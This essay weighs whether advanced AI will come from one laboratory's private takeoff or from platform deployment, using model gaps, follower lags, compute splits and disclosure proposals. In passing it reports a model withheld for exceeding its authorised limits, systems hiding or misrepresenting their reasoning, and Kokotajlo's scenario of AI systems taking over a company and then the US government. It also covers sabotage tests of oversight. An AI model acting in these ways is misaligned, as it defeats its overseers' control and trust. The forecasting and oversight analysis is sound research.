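If advanced AI comes from a sudden takeoff at one laboratory, the gap between that laboratory's internal and public models should grow. At Anthropic, the gap is now large enough to affect how outsiders see the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. METR also had scores for three internal models, and the argument fails when those are included. The internal models' scores also account for the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

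Rodriguez describes the three models as better than any the public had seen. The first of them finished training in July, so the public was at least three months behind by the time of METR's report in early November. In early 2026, one reader of *AI 2027* had guessed that companies got the best coding models only a month before everyone else. The extra months seem to help, since Anthropic's employees reported twice the productivity gain from the best internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. However, these reports come from the same informal polls that METR distrusted.

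Staff also have access to more AI than most customers, even when both use the same model. Anyone could in principle spend $7,000 a day on OpenAI's models, but few people outside an AI company have a reason to.

The gap between OpenAI's unreleased and released models became visible in mathematics. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, from a model it had not released. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians could therefore check the model's work without access to the model. This is unusually good evidence of a gap, though in a field where a computer can check the answers. It is weak evidence of whether the model would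 be equally far ahead at choosing research directions.

The gap between OpenAI and the public also did not mean that OpenAI was equally far ahead of its rivals. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, by late November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Google was producing new proofs too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company withdrew it over what Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and by late November it had released new versions of both models.

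In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from customers and uses it for research. A company may be less willing to do that with a model that ignores its instructions, since the model could do a lot of damage inside the laboratory. OpenAI had already restricted its own use of the original Astra on 7 August, when it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments after preliminary signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent, but researchers moved compute to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. A safety problem with one model can therefore slow work on that model while hardly reducing the total amount of research.

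Anthropic has tried to set a more general limit on its own use of new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

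Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had kept these promises, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. This is a fair criticism of the promises as a form of regulation. But two weeks would matter if the company kept to it. The three internal models finished training within about four months of each other, so each was the newest for only a month or two. A wait of 60 to 90 days could last longer than that, so the company might have a better model before it was allowed to use the previous one.

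Withholding a model can also reduce a laboratory's lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying the release of Mythos for four months. His remark suggests that the lead consists partly of having a better product on sale, and that rivals can catch up during a delay. In the simplest version of the single-lab pathway, by contrast, a laboratory extends its lead by using a model privately, and customers can wait.

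### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to skip products

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever thought this would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. SSI's plan fit the single-lab pathway more closely than Anthropic's or OpenAI's did, and it was close to the UberTool that Hanson had asked his readers to imagine.

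Investors were more willing to back such a plan than Hanson had expected. SSI had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product by November 2025, when Sutskever discussed its progress with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Gross had left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever had become chief executive.

Sutskever told Patel that SSI was less far behind in research than its budget suggested, because larger companies needed most of their chips to serve users and many of their staff to work on products and sales. This was a reasonable argument when those companies were losing money on their customers. It became weaker in 2026, as Anthropic's revenue came close to covering its operating costs, because the customers who use its chips also pay for more of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, over 40 times as much as SSI had raised in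 total.

Sutskever had also become less sure that SSI should skip products. He told Patel that the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because letting the world see and use the most powerful AI would help people prepare for it, which they find hard to do from reading alone. Even if SSI did go straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually.

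His idea of what the company was building had changed even more. He had previously described a finished mind that would know how to do every job when it left the laboratory. He now compared the system to a very bright teenager, eager to learn but not yet knowing much, who would have to learn each profession by working in it. Copies of the system would do this throughout the economy and might then combine what they had learned. SSI would still have to discover the learning method in private, as Davidson expects, but the system would do most of its learning at work, among the customers Sutskever had hoped to do without.

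## DeepSeek and other followers: how long a lead lasts

A laboratory that plans to build superintelligence in private needs a lead that lasts until it has finished. So far, rivals have often matched a new capability within months. The best-known example came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer a question. DeepSeek responded with R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, but adds that it did not fully catch up. According to the same essay, open models had taken more than a year to match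 GPT-4.

The lag depends on when one starts counting. The full version of o1 came out in early December 2024, only about six and a half weeks before R1. But OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before it released anything, so DeepSeek's research was probably more than four months behind.

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had longer to think. It did not publish its training method, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to copy. DeepSeek therefore had to develop its own method, but it had already published an important part of one in early 2024, months before o1-preview. In this technique, called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks them, and the algorithm makes the answers that beat the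 group's average more likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The technique saves compute because it does not need the second large network that a more common method uses to predict the marks.

DeepSeek applied this method to a strong language model it had just built. It found that rewarding correct final answers was enough to make the model reason at greater length and go back over its mistakes. It then published the training method and the weights, and described some approaches that had failed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

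DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked, which no company can hide once it has released a product. R1 is good evidence that a single powerful idea doesn't stay with one company for long, but weaker evidence about a lead made up of hundreds of small improvements, because a rival can't work those out by looking at the product.

### How far behind the followers were in 2026

Evaluators usually measure a follower's lag by how long ago the best closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers, was as good as the follower is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking alone. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to compare the best open and closed models on each day from January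 to late May, and in October it published a separate comparison for hacking.

| Tests | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 |
| US government benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| UK institute's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| UK institute's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK institute's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
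| Epoch's general index | best open model | 4 |
| Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The two GLM models come from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), another Chinese company. By the summer, DeepSeek was no longer the strongest follower, at least in hacking.

The two estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags, two months and eight, differ because they rely on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad. Epoch also finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public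 scores. The eight-month estimate therefore seems the better guide to V4 Pro's general ability.

Followers also do worse on long tasks. The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even at release. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

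These lags show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4. AISI also warns that the follower models it studied were matching closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and nobody yet knew how long followers would take to match them.

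A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that closed models had first reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, and GLM-5.2 might take much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

### How long anyone stays first

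Epoch AI also counted how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took first place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Companies can lead for longer than their models do. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change at the top, so some of these changes may be noise. Epoch reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind, with an average of 7 months.

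Public rankings leave out unreleased models, which is a larger problem for anyone judging the single-lab pathway. Epoch says its estimate of how far open models lag may be too short for this reason. In early November 2026, publicly available models were at least three months behind Anthropic's internal ones. A follower four months behind the best released model, with no unreleased models of its own, would then be about seven months behind the best model in existence. First place among released models could keep changing every seven weeks while one laboratory pulled steadily ahead with models it had not released.

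### How leads shrink and what could make them grow

Hanson expected innovations to spread too quickly for one project to pull far ahead. Publication is the most obvious way they spread, and DeepSeek's papers were as useful to OpenAI and Google as to anyone in China. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Kokotajlo has argued that AI progress owes a lot to rare, able people talking face to face. If he is right, a rival can learn a great deal by hiring one of them.

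A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's stronger model, a practice developers call distillation. The company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American companies want their government to regulate distillation.

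Distillation probably works less well in fields where the stronger model gives few useful answers. American and British government testers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at developing software attacks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Public models often refuse such requests, so a follower would have few good examples to copy. A follower also cannot distil a model it has no access to.

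Shared suppliers help followers too. When a chip company makes better chips, every developer that can buy them benefits. Google also sells time on its own chips to Anthropic. Chinese companies benefit less because American export controls restrict what they can buy.

A laboratory that wanted to keep its lead could publish nothing and use its best model only internally. That would stop distillation and slow imitation, though staff could still leave. The laboratory would also give up sales, and customers now pay for much of the leading laboratories' compute.

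Compute is harder to copy than an idea. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu's models have stayed within months of the frontier on several tests. Following seems to take much less compute than leading. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5, and Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

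That pattern might not hold if research is automated. A company's chips would then determine both how many AI researchers it had and how many experiments they could run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be short of both, and it would have less to copy if the leader kept its results private.

### Kokotajlo's argument about a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance at 30 percent or more that one AI project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. He nonetheless accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, which many people took to mean that no single project could dominate.

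Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because iron-hulled steamships could destroy them. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

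The remaining question was whether a project could keep such a lead. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it has kept to itself. The project with the largest private stock can use the most innovations, so it makes new ones slightly faster than any other project and its stock grows faster. In this model, it can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would be much the same as before. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb.

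Kokotajlo illustrated this with a leading project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years of ordinary progress (he gives 15 to 150, which seems to be a slip). By his own 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later identified a more serious mistake, which was that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less than three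 seconds. Public research is like the wind, so if most of a leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a lead of a few months to three years would be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get far enough ahead.

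### What a four-month lead could become

The Epoch index makes it possible to put numbers on this. Frontier models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before, according to Epoch AI. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag is worth 5 points. (Epoch's measured gap is larger, at 8 points, because its four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up once it is not clearly worse. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months, or 7.5 points.)

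If the leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, at 150 points a year, a four-month lead becomes 50 points, about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But whether the follower stays four months behind depends on what it does in the meantime.

| What happens to the follower | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months | Time behind after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It speeds up tenfold at the same moment | 5 points | 5 points | 12 days |
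| It gets 90% of the leader's gains from shared research | 10 points | 20 points | 7 weeks |
| It speeds up tenfold four months later | 50 points | 50 points | 4 months |
| It never speeds up | 50 points | 140 points | 11 months |

The second row illustrates Kokotajlo's wind analogy. The leader gets further ahead in points, while its lead in time falls from four months to seven weeks. OpenBrain's lead over China changes in much the same way in *AI 2027*.

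Followers have usually reached the leader's level after a delay, which would put them in the third row. They would do better if the leader sold its best model, because they could immediately use it for their own research, and worse if they had too few chips to run enough automated researchers. A follower in the last row would need more than nine years at its old pace to reach the position the leader held at the end of that single year.

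Even a 50-point lead might not give the leader much power over anyone. The index combines benchmark scores, and nobody knows what a model 50 points above today's best could do. The historical examples, such as Kokotajlo's steamships, are also about weapons that countries had already built, whereas a company with a much better model would still have to turn it into money, factories or weapons. A follower half a year behind can also still do a lot of harm. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

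Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that the time needed to do so could shrink as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gained control of the US government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, rather than one that went to war with the United States. He usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company.

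## What observations would tell the pathways apart

Much of the news about AI fits both pathways equally well. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but it would have done so whether customers were funding its private research or buying products that were themselves the main route to advanced AI. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but any software company with a good coding agent would want the same. Benchmark scores would also rise on either pathway.

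The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one pathway over the other. It is the probability of seeing the observation on one pathway divided by the probability of seeing it on the other. If revenue had a 95 percent chance of rising on each pathway, the ratio would be 1, and a rise would not favor either. A fall might favor the laboratory pathway, because a laboratory close to automating its research could turn customers away to free its chips, whereas a platform firm that did so would lose the users it needed to improve.

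The observations in this table should discriminate better, at least in principle.

| Observation | Single-lab pathway predicts | Platform pathway predicts | Reading by December 2026 | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-public gap | It grows, and the company uses the withheld models for research | It stays small, because models need users to improve | At least three months at Anthropic in early November | Safety problems also delay releases |
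| Split of compute | Research takes a growing share | Serving users takes a growing share | Research and training fell from about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half of its compute in 2025 | The amount spent on research still rose |
| Acceleration due to AI | It keeps growing with each new model | It levels off once staff have good tools | Progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast | The figure rests on one company's benchmarks |
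| Followers' lag | It lengthens once the leader automates its research | It depends mostly on access to users | 4 to 8 months on most tests | The tests cover only released models |
| Skill and deployment data | Skill comes first | Data come first | Skill came first in mathematics; most office work is unsettled | Computers can check proofs |
| Users and quality at equal compute | More users bring no consistent advantage | Firms with more users have better models | Google gained users while falling behind in coding | Its researchers were short of chips |
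| Tasks only groups of agents can solve | They are rare, or copies of one model solve them | They are common and involve many organisations | Teams did better at financial analysis and worse at planning | Teams often use more compute |
| Purchases of workplace data | They come mostly after AI has automated AI research | They are large from the start | Developers buy practice environments and experts' examples | Data for coding fit either pathway |

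### Why a company might withhold its best model

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used a chart from METR's report to compare, day by day, the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best one available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. If a point on that version is worth about the same as a point on Epoch's own, the gap is roughly four months of progress at the industry's recent rate of 15 points a year.

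Patel expects the gap between companies' internal and released models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that the same delay means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. He also expects the delays to get longer, because preparing a release slows down research. A company has to build safeguards and a user interface, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills such as designing PowerPoint slides, which are of little use in AI research. It may also fear that the government or the public will turn against it if every new model puts more people out of work.

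In August Patel had predicted the opposite, that companies would release their best models sooner. The two predictions depend on different ways of improving a model. If models learn mainly from use, keeping one private slows its improvement, but if the best use of a model is building its successor, preparing it for the public wastes researchers' time. Whether the gap grows or shrinks over the next year or two should therefore be a fairly good test.

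However, companies also withhold models because they fear the models are unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that AI is becoming more powerful faster than people are learning to control it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees want the companies to stop training new models, and researchers have found some advanced systems hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations of it. A company with that problem might also restrict a model's internal use, as OpenAI did with Astra. The size of the gap is therefore much more informative when one also knows how the company is using the model.

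### Who gets the chips

A takeoff inside a laboratory needs chips for research, while a platform needs them for its users. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a possible split of the leading company's compute in 2027: about 35 percent for experiments, 20 percent for generating synthetic training data, 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers, and about 20 percent each for training runs and outside customers.

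OpenAI, by contrast, has been devoting a smaller share of its compute to research and training. In 2024, it spent $3 billion on compute for training, about $1 billion on compute for research and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Research and training therefore made up about 70 percent of this spending, although the research figure is approximate because it spreads some costs over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that research and training took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

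This looks like a shift towards the platform pathway, but research spending was still growing. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if only 40 percent of that went to research and training, it would come to $20 billion, more than twice the projection for 2025.

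Compute used for research can also be hard to distinguish from compute used to serve customers. Running a model as an AI researcher, running it for a customer, and generating synthetic data all take the same kind of computation, which developers call inference. *Compute Forecast* describes a company that would use 45 to 50 percent of its compute for inference, but only about 20 percent to serve customers. Someone who saw only the inference total could easily think that half the company's compute served customers.

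Devoting a large share of compute to research does not prove that the research is automated. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese followers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company at the frontier has to use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which of many possible directions work, so OpenAI would need a great deal of research compute even if people did all the research.

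For the large platform firms, even the total compute used by their frontier laboratories is uncertain. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI is not sure that their laboratories use even half of it. The rest goes to cloud customers and other parts of the two companies.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in April 2024, and Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, methods that people developed. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

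A more direct way to measure AI's effect is to time people working with and without it. METR (2026) reported that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with AI in early 2025. In a later experiment, some of the same programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for newly recruited programmers was 4 percent less. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the experiment and AI may have helped those most. This problem could get worse as AI improves, since the people who benefit most have the most reason to refuse to work without it.

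Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's survey from May, participants thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. They expected their work to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Their estimates rose by 54 percent in the first year, but they forecast a rise of only 25 percent in the second. Even participants who felt they had gained a lot from AI did not expect the gains to accelerate.

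METR's findings at Anthropic surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Unexpected findings should change people's minds more than expected ones. But researchers at a platform firm would get some of the same benefit from AI assistants, so the findings are stronger evidence against a weak feedback loop than against the platform pathway.

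The next few measurements of the speed-up at Anthropic will matter more than the first. If it goes from 1.7 to 3 without an unusual increase in compute, the rise will be hard to explain as people getting used to better tools. If it is still about 1.7 at the end of 2027, the single-lab pathway will look much less likely. Measuring the change may be difficult, though, because Kinniment and colleagues already find the relevant abilities harder to measure than before.

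### Evidence that models need users

Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and Meta's frontier laboratory about 1.0 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal. Anthropic has fewer users than Meta, whose apps have billions, but it has had the stronger models. This is weak evidence about a firm whose users do their jobs through its assistant, because most people use Meta's apps to talk to friends or watch videos.

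"Equal compute" should also mean equal compute for research, because a firm with more users needs more chips to serve them. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, nearly 50% more than Anthropic. If half of those served users, OpenAI had about 870,000 for research, fewer than Anthropic's total. Comparing firms by total compute could therefore understate how useful users are for training.

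Developers could avoid most of these problems by training the same model with and without users' records, which they could do fairly cheaply with small models. The result would be especially useful if they tested the models on tasks that appeared in the records but that no program could grade.

Unreleased models have already become very good at mathematics, but this does little to tell the pathways apart. A computer can check many proofs, so Reed and Patel would expect a laboratory to make progress there without users, as would Davidson, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Jobs whose results a computer can't check are a better test. If a new model could manage a building site well on its first day, before its developer had collected any records of people doing so, that would be much stronger evidence, and it would support Davidson. If models kept making the same mistakes until they had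 worked on building sites for months, that would support Reed.

Patel says the available data do not yet show AI automating any white-collar job from beginning to end, though he thinks this may be only a year or two away. How the first such system learned its job will be better evidence of which pathway occurred than the date it arrives. Slow adoption would be weaker evidence for the platform pathway, because employers might distrust a system that already worked.

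Success by a group of agents would be evidence for the platform pathway if the task required agents or private data from several organisations, all using one firm's network. An example might be settling an insurance claim with records from a hospital, a garage and a bank that would not give their files to each other. Group success alone would not distinguish the pathways, because copies of one model inside a laboratory are also a group.

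When developers buy workplace data matters more than how much they spend in total. If Davidson is right, a laboratory can make its largest purchases after it has found a learning method that needs few examples, whereas if Reed is right, developers will have to pay hospitals, builders and law firms for records long before AI is good at those jobs. A purchase shows only what the buyer believes, however, and a developer could spend billions on data that it turns out not to need.

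### What outsiders could see in time

Anyone can follow new products, prices and scores on public benchmarks. Some companies also publish user numbers and revenue. OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its computers can draw, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A power figure gives a good idea of how many chips a company is using, but not of what it is using them for.

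Outsiders would see the platform pathway earlier than the single-lab pathway because more of its steps involve other people. A firm that wanted to learn from thousands of workplaces would have to change its contracts or pay for the data, and many employees would hear about it. A laboratory, however, could move 200,000 chips from serving customers to research without telling anyone. A lack of public signs is therefore weak evidence that no takeoff has started inside a laboratory.

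Followers' lag is the easiest of these observations to measure from outside, but it might change too late to be useful. If the leading laboratory sped up its research but released nothing new, followers would seem to be catching up. Outsiders might not see that followers had fallen behind until the laboratory's next release.

The earliest useful signs are mostly inside the companies. They include how many chips AI systems doing research are using, how often people have to step in to help them, and what the best unreleased model can do, all of which companies can already see. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish acknowledging that people outside the frontier laboratories find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast AI research is progressing.

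A company's public statements can also reveal less than it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. In a private version that METR read, the central estimate was only slightly under that figure. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell how close to the threshold of 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

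Even with the company's cooperation, METR's investigation took a small team 11 weeks and involved interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so an investigation of that length begun in early June would have been out of date by the time it finished. To get warning of a takeoff that fast, regulators would need evaluators already inside the company.

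### Proposals for measurement and disclosure

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) on internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. The report describes the practice, some possible threats, and how existing rules could in theory cover it. Apollo warns that outside researchers may understand internally deployed systems least of all, because developers may never let anyone else use them. Apollo acknowledged that it had little information about how companies used their models at the time, so the report is more useful as an argument for disclosure than as a description of what companies were doing.

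Most AI rules still apply mainly when a company releases a system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this is a problem because internal systems get no scrutiny from customers and journalists, even though a company's choices about how to use these systems help determine what its next public system can do. When customers and journalists notice faults in a released product, the company often fixes them.

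*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for companies and independent groups to track, with government support. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. This share should rise if AI takes over researchers' work, but it would also rise if the company simply trained larger models. Another is how researchers spend their time. A move from writing code to reviewing it would fit either pathway, but it would be a much clearer sign of automation if researchers no longer chose which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record incidents in which AI undermines the research process.

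*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises measures such as test scores, efficiency gains and staff opinions as lagging indicators of automation, and asks what value of any of them should make a company stop. Chan and colleagues suggest testing oversight by directing an AI to sabotage experiments and checking whether the usual monitoring catches it. The paper agrees that this is useful but argues that companies should also check whether their staff still understand the research that AI does. A company could pass every sabotage test even if none of its staff could explain why its latest model worked.

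In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) asked for larger and better-designed staff surveys and more leading indicators. METR said that, based only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But it had since seen other evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do research in some important areas.

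Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to apply to AI models before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News describes in detail in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. Government-approved auditors would test the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it to the public.

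Evaluators could help distinguish the pathways, even if they never stopped anything, because they could see how a company divided its chips and what its best model could do. METR has shown that such access is possible by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But evaluators can warn the public only about what the companies let them publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

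Patel and Brinton would require more than a waiting period. Patel wants companies to release each model publicly at least 90 days before using it to build a successor, and Brinton would let them use only released models for research. Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous to release, letting it build the next one is even more dangerous. He would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up during the 90 days.

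If every company had to follow such a rule, the internal-public gap would stop being useful evidence, because it would depend on the law rather than on the company's strategy. Outsiders could test the model themselves, which would be better evidence, but they would still not know how much compute the company was using to run it. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

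Investors already get some of this information. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month to its next pre-training run, weeks before Amodei announced the delay as a safety measure. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so this is better evidence than a blog post. But companies disclose such things because they affect profits, and a rapid takeoff might be well under way before its details appeared in an annual report.

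### Combining the evidence

Suppose someone begins with even odds on the two pathways. She learns that a company is keeping its best models private and using them for research, and judges this twice as likely under the single-lab pathway as under the platform pathway. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 1 by 2 gives 2 to 1, or about a 67 percent chance that the single-lab pathway is right.

She then learns that the company's models get better at office jobs only after months of use in offices. If this is 1.5 times as likely on the platform pathway, she divides 2 by 1.5 and gets odds of about 1.33 to 1, or 57 percent. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, a fairly strong piece of evidence moves her from 50 to 67 percent, and a weaker piece on the other side undoes more than half of that change.

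Multiplying ratios in this way is correct only if each ratio measures what its evidence adds to the rest. The growth of the internal-public gap at Anthropic, the 1.9-fold acceleration in its benchmark scores and its employees' estimates of their own productivity all depend partly on the same few unreleased models. Treating them as three independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the odds of the single-lab pathway from even to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But suppose that, given the gap, each of the other two is only 1.1 times as likely on the single-lab pathway as on the platform pathway. The combined ratio would then be 2 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 2.4, and the probability would be 71 percent.

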